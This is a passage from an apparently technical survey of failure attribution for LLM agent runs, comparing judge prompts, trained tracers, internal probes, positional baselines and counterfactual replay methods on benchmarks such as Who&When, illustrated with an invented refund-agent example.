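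The low figure on the coding tasks makes sense, since an agent can usually replace a bad edit with a better one. But the figure depends heavily on how "unrecoverable" is defined. When Naagarajan and Streif asked only whether the reference patch would still apply to the changed files, the share of unrecoverable runs rose from 7.6% to 52.4%.

For an omission, they place the label by convention at the point where the agent gave up, meaning the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool. That is a usable starting point for a test, but the convention nearly guarantees that the label falls at the end of the run, and it doesn't explain why the agent gave up. The correction-based definition does a little better here, since replacing the hand-off with the right reservation change would have fixed the four-step run. But in a longer run, the agent may have had a dozen chances to make the missing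 change, and it is hard to say which one it should have taken.

### When there are several errors

Many runs have the opposite problem of too many candidates. TRAIL is a collection of agent traces in which people have marked the errors. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that it contains 148 traces and 841 errors. Of the 143 traces that Naagarajan and Streif analysed, 81.1% had more than one marked passage, and the average was about four. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and read files.

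Those counts overstate the number of separate causes. In one Magentic-One run with more than 20 marked failures, many are repeats of the browsing agent failing to find information for the requested date. Fixing the cause of the first might well prevent the others.

Separate errors are a more serious problem for a single label. Suppose the refund agent had opened the outdated policy and also misread the order's value as €280. It would have paid 15% of that, or €42. Correcting only the policy would change the payment to €20, because the current policy pays 10% up to a cap of €20. Correcting only the value would change it to €27. The customer gets the correct €18 only if both errors are fixed, so a developer who fixes one and sees the run fail again may wrongly conclude that that error didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues' definition can hide this problem, because the imagined correction also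 fixes the later steps.

Yeh and colleagues therefore define a set of failure-contributing steps. A step belongs to the set if its action was wrong given what came before (an invented fact, a bad tool call or a failure to handle a tool's error) and the error contributed to the failure without being corrected later. They don't require that correcting this step alone would rescue the run, partly because annotators have no perfect replacement action to insert and can't regenerate the rest of the run. As a result, someone has to judge whether an error "contributed" without an experiment to confirm it.

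### One label or several

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a failed run often has several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer will count some good answers as wrong. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps.

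Three experienced engineers independently marked the failure-inducing steps in 289 runs for a study by In and colleagues. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers keep all of these steps and rank them by the share of engineers who marked them, so that developers can start with the steps that all three marked.

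Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, because In and colleagues deliberately gave annotators no guidance on what a correct run should look like and let them mark as many steps as they liked. Studies that asked a narrower question report higher agreement. Chen and colleagues got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa, across their main labels, but their annotators started from a draft written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar. These studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't estimate from their results how much of the disagreement a precise definition would remove.

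The ranking can also mislead about causes, because agreement shows how easy an error is to see, not how much it mattered. In the refund trace, all three annotators might mark the €27 payment, while only the one who checked the policy's date would mark step 3. The ranking would then put step 3, which most needs repair, at the bottom.

A single label is easiest to justify when the cause of the failure is known in advance. *ReCast* (2026) describes how runs are labeled in Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. Its makers take a successful run, insert one error, and keep the result only if the run now fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known wrong step. Nobody has to guess which of several mistakes caused the failure, and having one label per run makes it simple to score a method.

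Inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted errors with natural failures. A simple classifier that saw only one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors but lost to it on the natural ones. This suggests that an inserted error is often recognisable from its own step, whereas a natural one may only look wrong when compared with something earlier in the run. The outdated policy is an error of that kind. A run that was succeeding until somebody inserted one error also can't show how to label a run with two independent causes.

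For regression tests, it seems best to keep every plausible step in the notes and attach a single step to each test. This gives each test a definite starting point without assuming that the run had only one cause. The refund run with two errors would produce one test for choosing the policy and another for reading the order's value.

### Choosing a definition for a test

A test of the agent's choice should start just before the earliest divergence point. For the refund agent, the test restores the situation after step 2, before the outdated policy enters the context, and checks whether the agent opens the current policy. If the agent makes the same mistake in every run, the developer can still find the divergence point by asking which correction would have led to success.

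A guard is a check in the harness that runs before a tool call and can block it. Chen and colleagues' definition is the useful one for a guard, because a guard has to act before failure becomes inevitable. Here the guard would compare the amount at step 9 with the current policy and block the €27 payment. If the guard is ordinary code, its test doesn't need the model, so the developer can pass it the recorded payment request and get the same answer every time. If the system relies on a checking agent instead, the test needs to start where that agent receives the bad result.

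A test for an omission has to check that the agent does the missing work, because there is no harmful call to block. It has to start before the agent gives up, early enough that the agent can still do that work.

The test of the agent and the test of the guard can't replace each other. If the team tests only the guard, that test will keep passing even if a new version of the agent opens the outdated policy in every run. The guard will stop each payment, and customers with late orders will never receive their money.

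## Locating the step by reading the trace

After choosing a definition of the decisive step, a developer still has to find that step, sometimes among a hundred others. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step responsible for a failure and, in a multi-agent system, the agent that took it. The methods that need the least compute use only the log. Most of them give it to a language model, called the judge, without rerunning the agent.

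### Three ways to put the question

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of asking a judge about the 184 failed runs in Who&When. Of these runs, 126 came from teams of agents assembled by algorithms and average about nine steps. The other 58 came from systems designed by people and are several times longer.

With the *all-at-once* method, the judge reads the task and the whole log, then names the agent and the step. This takes a single call, and the judge can see how each early decision turned out. In a long log, though, it may overlook the mistake or miscount the steps.

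With the *step-by-step* method, the judge reads the log from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive mistake has just happened, and stops at the first yes. Each question is narrow, but the judge can't see later steps, and one false alarm ends the search. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has only a 38% chance of reaching step 20.

In a *binary search*, the judge picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, discards the other half and repeats. A run of 64 steps takes six choices. If the judge makes each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all six right in 53% of runs. In the invented refund example, the policy lookup at step 3 returned a document as usual, but the policy was outdated. Steps 7 to 12 contain the €27 and the irreversible payment. A judge that picks those steps discards step 3 and can't return to it.

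The best accuracy reported in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were also too inaccurate at identifying the step to be useful.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three methods with current models, alongside its own method and four other recent ones. The table gives the percentages for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The last column covers 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, the larger benchmark with inserted errors.

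| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 64.3 |
| AgentRx | 59.8 | 38.6 | 68.0 |
| DeepDebug | 58.7 | 38.6 | 68.7 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 70.3 |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6 | 42.9 | 72.0 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 80.3 |

Among the three original methods, reading the whole trace at once is still the best way to find the agent at fault on Who&When and the worst way to find the step. On TraceElephant, though, Chen and colleagues found the step most often with this method, in 28.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% when reading step by step and 12.9% with binary search.

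The strongest commercial models do much better than the models of 2025, even with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 50.8% and 35.7%. The percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so one run changes a score by 3.6 points and small differences between models mean little.

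### Giving the judge evidence first

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' method, checks the run step by step against explicit constraints. It derives these from the tools' schemas, which specify what arguments each tool accepts, and from the policies the agent has to follow. Each constraint has a guard, a condition that determines when it applies. AgentRx records every violation with the evidence for it, and the judge then uses this record to choose the decisive step.

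For the refund agent, the guard might be "the agent is issuing compensation" and the constraint "the amount is at most 10% of the order's value and at most €20". The €27 payment at step 9 violates this constraint. A second constraint could require any policy the agent opens to be the current version, which would catch step 3. Both constraints depend on the current policy. If AgentRx took its rule from the outdated document in the trace, which allows 15% with no cap, the €27 payment would pass.

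Barke and colleagues labelled 115 failed runs to test AgentRx. The runs came from τ-bench, Magentic-One and Flash, a system that handles incidents in cloud services. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of Who&When runs, depending on the model, more than twice the 15% to 18% for the all-at-once method. On the Who&When Pro sample, AgentRx did no better than a single prompt.

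DeFA adds a different kind of evidence, a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps. Some links come from the way the system works, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model infers others from the content, for example when a calculation uses a number that an earlier step retrieved. DeFA then marks suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and how later steps used it. The judge compares the candidate steps and assesses whether a correct action at each one was possible and would have made the run succeed.

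In one Who&When run, a browsing agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. An assistant compares it with another ranking at step 16, and step 19 reports that the two lists share five films, but the correct answer is six. The ranking from step 12 has the missing film in tenth place, but the assistant leaves it out and puts the eleventh film in its top ten. The links show that the retrieval was right and the comparison was wrong, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the error, which matches the benchmark's label.

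To test whether the links between candidate steps help, Deng and colleagues removed the links but kept the same steps. Accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the gain doesn't come merely from asking the model more questions. But DeFA still found the labelled step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, where developers most need help.

The other recent methods combine similar techniques. ErrorProbe looks for local anomalies and works backwards from visible symptoms. DeepDebug reads the whole log, investigates parts of it and checks its own findings. CockpitHAT uses several models as analysts and weights their conclusions by confidence.

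### Dividing the log

Judges struggle with long logs, so several methods narrow the search to a region before choosing a step. DeFA divides a long run into segments and shows the model the full text of one segment with summaries of the others. When Deng and colleagues removed this division, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The summaries matter because an early step may look wrong only when the model knows what happened twenty steps later.

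Narrowing by agent is less effective, at least with small models. Zheng and colleagues had models name the responsible agent first and then choose a step. On the long runs, this raised Qwen 7B's agent accuracy from 46% to 64%, but the model found the right step in only 7% of them. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, so identifying the agent can still leave many steps to search. If the judge picks the wrong region or agent, it can't find the right step by searching within it.

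Another approach is to judge each part of the run separately. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the evaluation company Deepchecks that scores each span, a recorded unit of activity such as one model call or one tool call. The system rates spans from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output follows the instructions and whether the tool call achieved its purpose. A low score marks the span as failed, and the failure passes up to whatever larger operation contains it. The system also checks the run as a whole separately.

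Span checks and whole-run checks find different faults. In one run, an agent had to read two figures from a YouTube video but invented them instead. The span checks caught the invention and a malformed tool call, but missed that the agent had never retrieved relevant evidence and had wasted effort repeating failed attempts. The whole-run checks caught those last two faults but missed the malformed call.

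On TRAIL, the collection of annotated traces, 82.3% of the spans this system flagged in research tasks carried an annotated error, compared with 29.2% when the same model, GPT-5.4, read each trace in one go. On coding tasks the figures were 86.0% and 7.0%, and 22.6% of the traces were too long for the model's context when read in one go. Madvil and colleagues call this measure localization accuracy, but it isn't comparable with the step accuracies above because it gives the share of flagged spans that were right. A system that flagged one error correctly per trace and missed five others would score 100%. The measure also doesn't test whether the system can tell which error decided the run's outcome.

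### Trained tracers

A model trained for attribution can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge, but it is difficult to get enough labelled failures to train one. *AgenTracer*, a 2026 conference paper, produces them automatically by inserting faults into runs and by replaying failed runs with changed steps. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, *AgenTracer* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 such failures. The tracer beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Those models date from 2025, so the result doesn't show that a small tracer beats a current large model.

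*StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn the text of each step into numbers. A small network then checks for unusual changes from step to step, which takes far less computation than repeated calls to a judge. It also uses each step's position to focus on early steps.

Scoring steps one at a time can point to the wrong step, because the steps after a mistake inherit it and often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover. A scorer that looks for the strangest step may well pick one of those attempts instead of the click.

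Their method, SOAP, passes suspicion backwards. It runs the log through a small open model and gives each step $i$ a base score $S_i$, which is high when the model's internal representation of the step lacks patterns common in a reference set of runs. It also measures how much attention the model pays to step $i$ while reading a later step $t$, and turns this into a weight $w_{i,t}$. The final score is

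$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

The fraction is the average base score of the later steps, weighted by how much each depends on step $i$. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that average counts. A normal-looking step can therefore rank first if strange steps depend heavily on it, as the payment in the refund example depends on the outdated policy.

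With Qwen3.5-9B as the reading model, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. ErrorProbe, with the same model, reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP builds its reference set from a collection of failed runs, which don't need step labels. But Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a separate fifth of the runs to choose settings such as $\gamma$, so a team with no labelled failures would have to guess those settings or borrow them.

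### What the judge gets to read

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. Their TraceElephant traces also include each step's full input and metadata describing the agents' configuration and the system's design. To measure how much this information helps, they removed it and repeated the attribution. The judge here was an agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed.

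| What the judge could read | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The judge found the right step in about 29 more of the 220 runs when it had the full trace than when it had the version without inputs or metadata. Inputs matter more than metadata for finding the step. A log of outputs alone would show the refund agent using a rate of 15%, but not the date on the document it had read. Telling the judge the correct answer also raised step accuracy, from 26.1% to 30.3%. A developer investigating the refund knows that the company owed €18 and should include that in the prompt.

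For coding agents, much of the missing information may already be in the run directory, scattered across logs, edited files and test output. CodeTracer converts this directory into a structured trace. A team whose tracing software kept only token counts may be able to recover part of the run this way if it still has the directory.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro* to remove doubt about the labels. They replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, then insert an error. The resulting failures cover text, images and video, and each label gives the error's type and location.

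Judges do far better on these runs. In Deng and colleagues' sample, a single all-at-once prompt found the step about 70% of the time with each of three models, compared with 15% to 18% on Who&When. Of the more elaborate methods, only DeFA improved much on the single prompt, by 6 to 11 points. On 100 runs with images or video, DeFA found the step 78% to 80% of the time, and the single prompt found it 68% of the time.

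A team shouldn't expect 70% on its own failures. Everything before an inserted error comes from a successful run, so the first step that looks wrong is usually the inserted error. A natural failure may contain several earlier mistakes that the agent corrected. The traces can also be much longer. *LongRCA Bench* collects 1,140 natural failures, and its examples include root causes at steps 52 and 76.

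A judge that finds the right step may still misidentify the error. On the same Who&When Pro runs, the all-at-once judges named the right type of error only 26% to 28% of the time, and DeFA at most 41%. A developer can start reading at the reported step but should be more skeptical of the accompanying diagnosis.

### What small models represent internally

The study by Zheng and colleagues asks whether models that answer badly nevertheless contain the information needed to answer well. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. While a model read a log, they recorded its activations at the end of each step and used labelled runs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier with the score

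$$s(x) = w^\top \hat x + b$$

Here $\hat x$ is the standardised list of activations for one step, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe selects the step with the highest score.

For Qwen 7B, the best of three prompts found the labelled step in 14.3% of short runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On long runs the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The other models showed similar gaps.

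The researchers used some of this information to improve the model's answers by connecting parts of the model that otherwise interact only weakly. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, attend mostly to the labelled step. Others strongly influence the step number that the model writes. The researchers' method, *grafting*, takes a vote among the heads that locate the step and adds the winning answer to the heads that influence the number. It raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs to 30.2%. Grafting needs labelled runs to find the right heads, but the new run doesn't need a label.

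The probes have an advantage over the prompts because they are trained on the benchmark's own labels. They may partly be picking up the annotators' habits, including where in a run the label usually falls. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at two places in every layer, and the best of dozens of probes can look good by chance on a small test set. The finding is also limited to small models. GPT-5.6 Terra's plain answer was 52.4% accurate on short runs, better than any of the probes. If a team can send its logs to a commercial model, asking that model is simpler and seems to work at least as well.

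### Rules that don't read the trace

The position of the labeled step can also inflate other methods' scores. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of τ-bench failures, it was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of runs. Most of these failures were omissions, which by convention are labeled at the point where the agent gave up. A method that scored 90% on the third set would do worse than this rule, which ignores the text.

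They therefore report *positional lift*, the gain over the best simple rule:

$$L(f) = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the share of runs in which method $f$ names the labelled step. $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that choosing it doesn't inflate the baseline, and this is repeated many times. A method clears the baseline if its lift over $A_{\text{pos}}$ remains positive after allowing for sampling error.

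The calculation requires only the labels' positions and a method's accuracy, so Naagarajan and Streif could apply it to published Who&When results. Besides AgenTracer, the methods behind these results include RAFFLES, which has models reason about possible faults; CORRECT, which retrieves descriptions of known errors; and CHIEF, which builds a causal graph.

| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Lift, in points | Clears? |
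|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Short | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given it | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When result | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
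| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When result | Long | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Always naming the second step also ignores the text, and it beats all three rules on the short runs. It is right in 26.0% of them, slightly more often than the best original method. The methods that beat the baseline on the short runs also beat this rule by a wide margin.

None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent traces beat the baseline after correction for multiple tests. The methods included a GPT-4o judge but no current frontier model. Two small judges did beat the baseline on written solutions to maths problems, where the label marks the first wrong line and position is a poor guide to it, so the measure can detect real skill. The always-last rule also loses its advantage when the label marks a real event. On 38 failures with a decisive step that replay could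 verify, the best positional rule scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the newer results. Using the best of the three positional rules on each part of Who&When gets 27 of the 184 runs right, or 14.7%. All-at-once prompting with three current models scored 14.7% to 17.9%, so it finds the exact step hardly more often than the rules do. AgentRx, at 36% to 40%, and DeFA, at 49% to 53%, score far higher. SOAP also appears clearly better than the rules, as do the probes on short runs. StepFinder reports that it significantly outperforms judges on Who&When, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured it at 15.9% on short runs and 13.3% on long ones, about the same as the rules.

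Scores that accept near misses need a baseline scored with the same tolerance. The all-at-once judges came within three steps of the label in 61% to 73% of Who&When runs, but in a nine-step run, always naming the middle step would also come that close unless the label is on the first or last step. *Error Trace Regression* reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for finding root causes, but the step's position is one of the two inputs to its model, so a comparison with rules that choose a step by position alone would help here too. The audit by Naagarajan and Streif doesn't cover Who&When Pro, whose high scores need the same comparison.

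Even after this correction, small benchmarks can't show which method is best. With 126 runs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. *CatchBench* ranks a frontier model first in its own test of 126 runs, but that model is one of eight judges whose results are too close to separate clearly.

### When judge and label mean different things

Judges do poorly on omissions partly because the standard prompt asks for the decisive step without explaining that an omission is labelled at the step where the agent gives up. A judge may reasonably look for the earlier decision that led there. In 32 τ-bench failures with at least six steps, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only 6 times. In seven shorter runs, where early and late steps nearly coincide, it matched every label.

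Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation by adding the convention to the prompt of another judge, Mistral-Small-24B. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another, and no individual answer got worse. The always-last rule still did better on both sets, with 88% and 67%. The missing convention therefore explains most of the judge's apparent errors on the first set, but on the second the judge still missed most labels even with the convention in its prompt.

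In and colleagues go further, concluding that models seemed bad at failure attribution largely because existing benchmarks accept only one explanation per failure. The higher scores of 2026 only partly fit this view. DeFA and the stronger commercial models scored higher against the original labels, so some of the gain must come from better reading of the traces.

For someone writing a regression test, a judge that disagrees with the label may still be right. For an omission, an early step where the agent went wrong is a more useful starting point than the final hand-off. The developer should put the chosen definition in the prompt and ask for several candidate steps, with evidence for each. DeFA's list of candidates contained the labelled step in 83.2% of Who&When runs, although its first choice matched the label in only 52.7%. Such a list could reduce the work to a few experiments in a hundred-step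 run, but it helps less in a nine-step run, where several steps make up much of the log.

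## Confirming the step by changing it and running the agent again

A judge that reads the refund trace might name step 3, where the agent opened the outdated policy, or step 9, where it paid €27. Developers can test such suggestions with a *counterfactual replay*, in which they restore the state before a step, change that step and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds much more often than it would have without the change, the step mattered.

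For each candidate step, the developer does the following:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to the moment before the step.
2. Execute a replacement action and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue to the end, then apply the checker.
4. Repeat this several times.
5. Do it all again with the agent's original action instead of the replacement, and compare the two success rates.

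The fifth item is the *placebo replay*, which shows how often the agent recovers without a correction. It estimates $V(t)$, the agent's chance of success after taking its original action at step $t$. The corrected replay estimates its chance of success after a better action. Both estimates assume that the restored state matches the original, which developers have to check separately.

Suppose a developer tests two steps of the refund run, with five continuations of each kind. The counts are invented.

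| Step | Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes after the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Open the current policy | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| 9 | Pay €18 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 points |

Correcting step 9 is the better repair, but step 9 is not the earliest cause. The replacement for step 9 contains the right amount, so the developer has done the work the agent got wrong. An agent that keeps opening the outdated policy would need the same help with every late order. The result at step 3 is more useful for testing the agent's choice of document, because it shows that the agent usually gets the remaining steps right once it has the right one.

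Five continuations are enough for step 9 but not really for step 3. If the replacement at step 3 had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the corrected group by chance about 10% of the time. For the result at step 9, the figure is 0.4%.

### How often agents recover without a correction

Developers often skip the placebo and count any successful rerun as a repair. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested whether such successes are good evidence of a repair. They collected 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems and restarted each task from the beginning up to three times, which rescued 6.9% of the runs. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of those 162 attempts failed. The model ran at temperature 0, which is meant to reduce random variation, but reruns still didn't reliably repeat the original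 result.

A rerun can succeed even though the original fault remains. In one of their rescued runs, the task was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the observations. On a rerun the agents still didn't retrieve the data. They answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer.

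To keep the steps before the change the same, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every model output and tool result. For a replay, it restarts the agents and gives them the recorded outputs and results, as long as each new request matches the recorded one. At the chosen step, it switches to live models and tools. They compared three ways of choosing where to intervene, with one attempt per failed run. Intervening at the last step rescued 1.3% of runs, and intervening at a random step rescued 3.7%. Choosing a step that rules and a model judge had flagged as suspicious rescued 20.1%.

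That is a large difference, but at the flagged steps the agent also received instructions tailored to the symptom, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of finding the step from the benefit of the advice. It also didn't test a placebo instruction at those steps. When Luan and colleagues replayed runs from the annotated failure without a correction, the same failure returned in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for full restarts. Some of the remaining variation came from outside the agents. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests.

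The recovery rate depends heavily on the task. *MASIF* (2026) compares replays with and without a correction for seven combinations of multi-agent system and task. In four of them, correcting a faulty step rescued substantially more runs than replaying it unchanged. But on maths problems from the GSMPlus collection, unchanged replays rescued 42.1% of the failed runs, and the corrections had no clear additional benefit. A developer who tried only the corrections on these problems would have concluded that they worked.

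### Four ways to run the experiment

Published methods differ in what they change and in what counts as confirmation. The table compares *DoVer* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *REFLECT* by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *CausalFlow* by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) and *Causal Agent Replay* by Shah (2026).

| Method | What it changes | How it scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The lead agent's plan, or its instructions to another agent | Success or measurable progress in at least two of three runs |
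| REFLECT | The conversation, by adding a repair message | Whether failure becomes success; the result then revises the diagnosis |
| CausalFlow | One step, with three alternative corrections | Whether any of the three leads to success |
| Causal Agent Replay | The action, its result, the earlier context or the model; or nothing, with the step drawn again | The change in the failure rate over many continuations |

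DoVer divides a failed run at the points where the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model names a suspicious step and writes a correction, and the agents run three times from that step with the correction applied. DoVer counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but at least two follow the correction and get at least a fifth further through the task's milestones, the diagnosis is partially validated. If at least two follow the correction without that much progress, it is refuted. Any other result is inconclusive.

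In two sets of web tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the corrected runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% on an easier set. Results were inconclusive for 67% and 58% of the two harder sets and 29% of the easier one, often because an agent couldn't do what the correction required. In one run, the correction was to have the browsing agent jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled one page at a time. The experiment revealed a missing tool rather than a wrong decision. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, after which DoVer's corrections could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

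"Refuted" is a strong word for the remaining failures. It fits one case, in which the correction told an agent to open a file it had already opened. But when a run contains two independent errors, correcting one can leave the result wrong even if the diagnosis was right. "Validated" can also overstate the evidence, because DoVer doesn't compare its corrections with a placebo. If an agent recovers by itself 42% of the time, a useless correction will still produce at least two successes in three runs about 38% of the time. DoVer's best result is a 49.0% success rate on GSMPlus, where *MASIF* reports that 42.1% of failed runs succeed when replayed unchanged. Much of the 49% may therefore be spontaneous recovery, although the two studies used different failed runs, so the difference between their figures isn't a proper estimate of the corrections' effect.

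In REFLECT, a model identifies a step as the cause of the failure, tests a repair based on that diagnosis, and then reconsiders the diagnosis by comparing the failed and repaired runs. Lin and colleagues report that REFLECT was more accurate on four benchmarks than other methods using the same model for diagnosis, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use. The placebo and wrong-step controls ran at temperature 0.2, but the repaired runs used temperature 0, so some of the difference between them could come from the temperature.

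CausalFlow makes a small edit to one step and recomputes the later steps. A model proposes three such edits for each step $i$. Writing $\tau^{(i,j)}$ for the run after the $j$th edit, and $S$ for 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, the step's causal responsibility score is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(i)=\max_{j=1,2,3} S\bigl(\tau^{(i,j)}\bigr)$$

CausalFlow confirms a step if at least one of three edits to it makes the run succeed. For an agent that recovers by itself 20% of the time, three useless edits would produce at least one success in about 49% of cases. Among the edits that work, CausalFlow keeps the one that shares the most text with the original step. This is sensible, since a model that rewrites a whole step may just solve the task from scratch.

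Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But they reran the later steps only on a benchmark of short Python programs. On the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the edited run would succeed. Such predictions may be useful, but they rely on a model's judgment of what would have happened, which rerunning the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

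### Drawing the same step again

Causal Agent Replay is the most formal of the four methods. Shah treats a run as a *structural causal model*, a set of rules that describe how each variable arises from earlier ones. At step $k$, the agent has a context $s_k$, draws an action $a_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$ and receives a result $o_k$. When the run ends, an outcome function gives it a score $y$. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, overrides one of these variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. The developer can force a different action, replace the tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model from that step on.

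The fifth intervention, resampling, has the same agent choose again from the same context, with no rule changed. The success rate after resampling step $k$ estimates $V(k-1)$, while the success rate of a placebo replay, which keeps the original action, estimates $V(k)$. The difference is the loss at that step. Resampling step 3 also shows that the old refund agent would pass a test of its policy choice about 70% of the time, even though the placebo replay of that step rarely succeeds.

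Comparing the effects of resampling different steps can identify a step that didn't cause the failure. Resampling step 1 of the refund run would also make about 70% of runs succeed, because the agent gets another chance to pick the right policy at step 3. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step where resampling has an effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

The step this rule selects depends on the number of continuations. In the refund example, which uses invented probabilities, resampling any step from 4 to 8 rescues 10% of runs, and resampling step 9 rescues 4%. With 20 continuations per step, these effects may look like zero, and the rule may select step 3. With several hundred, it would almost certainly select step 9, because that is the last step where a new decision can save the run. A developer who uses the rule should look at the size of the effects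 as well as the selected step.

Like $V$, resampling misses any mistake the agent makes every time. *Before the Fall* addresses this by comparing the probability of failure from a prefix with the probability from the start of the task. Of 25 natural failures by small models, 5 were failures of ability already present at the start, 13 had a later prefix from which failure was more likely, and 7 were unstable. For the five failures of ability, searching for the step where the chance of success fell would have wasted computing time.

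When errors interact, Causal Agent Replay divides the blame with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Let $v(A)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in a set $A$ keep their original actions and the agent resamples all the others. Put the $n$ steps in some order and fix them at their original actions one at a time. The contribution of step $i$ is the rise in the probability of failure when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

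$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(A_i\cup\{i\})-v(A_i)\bigr]$$

Here $A_i$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in that order, which need not be their order in the run.

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. If both steps are resampled, the probability of failure is $0.3^2=0.09$. Keeping the bad action at one step raises it to 0.3, and keeping both raises it to 1. The first bad action kept therefore adds 0.21 and the second adds 0.70, so each step contributes 0.455 when averaged over the two orders. Shah built a synthetic model of this kind with a third step that had no influence, and got estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third. Correcting one step at a time would make each of the two look fully responsible.

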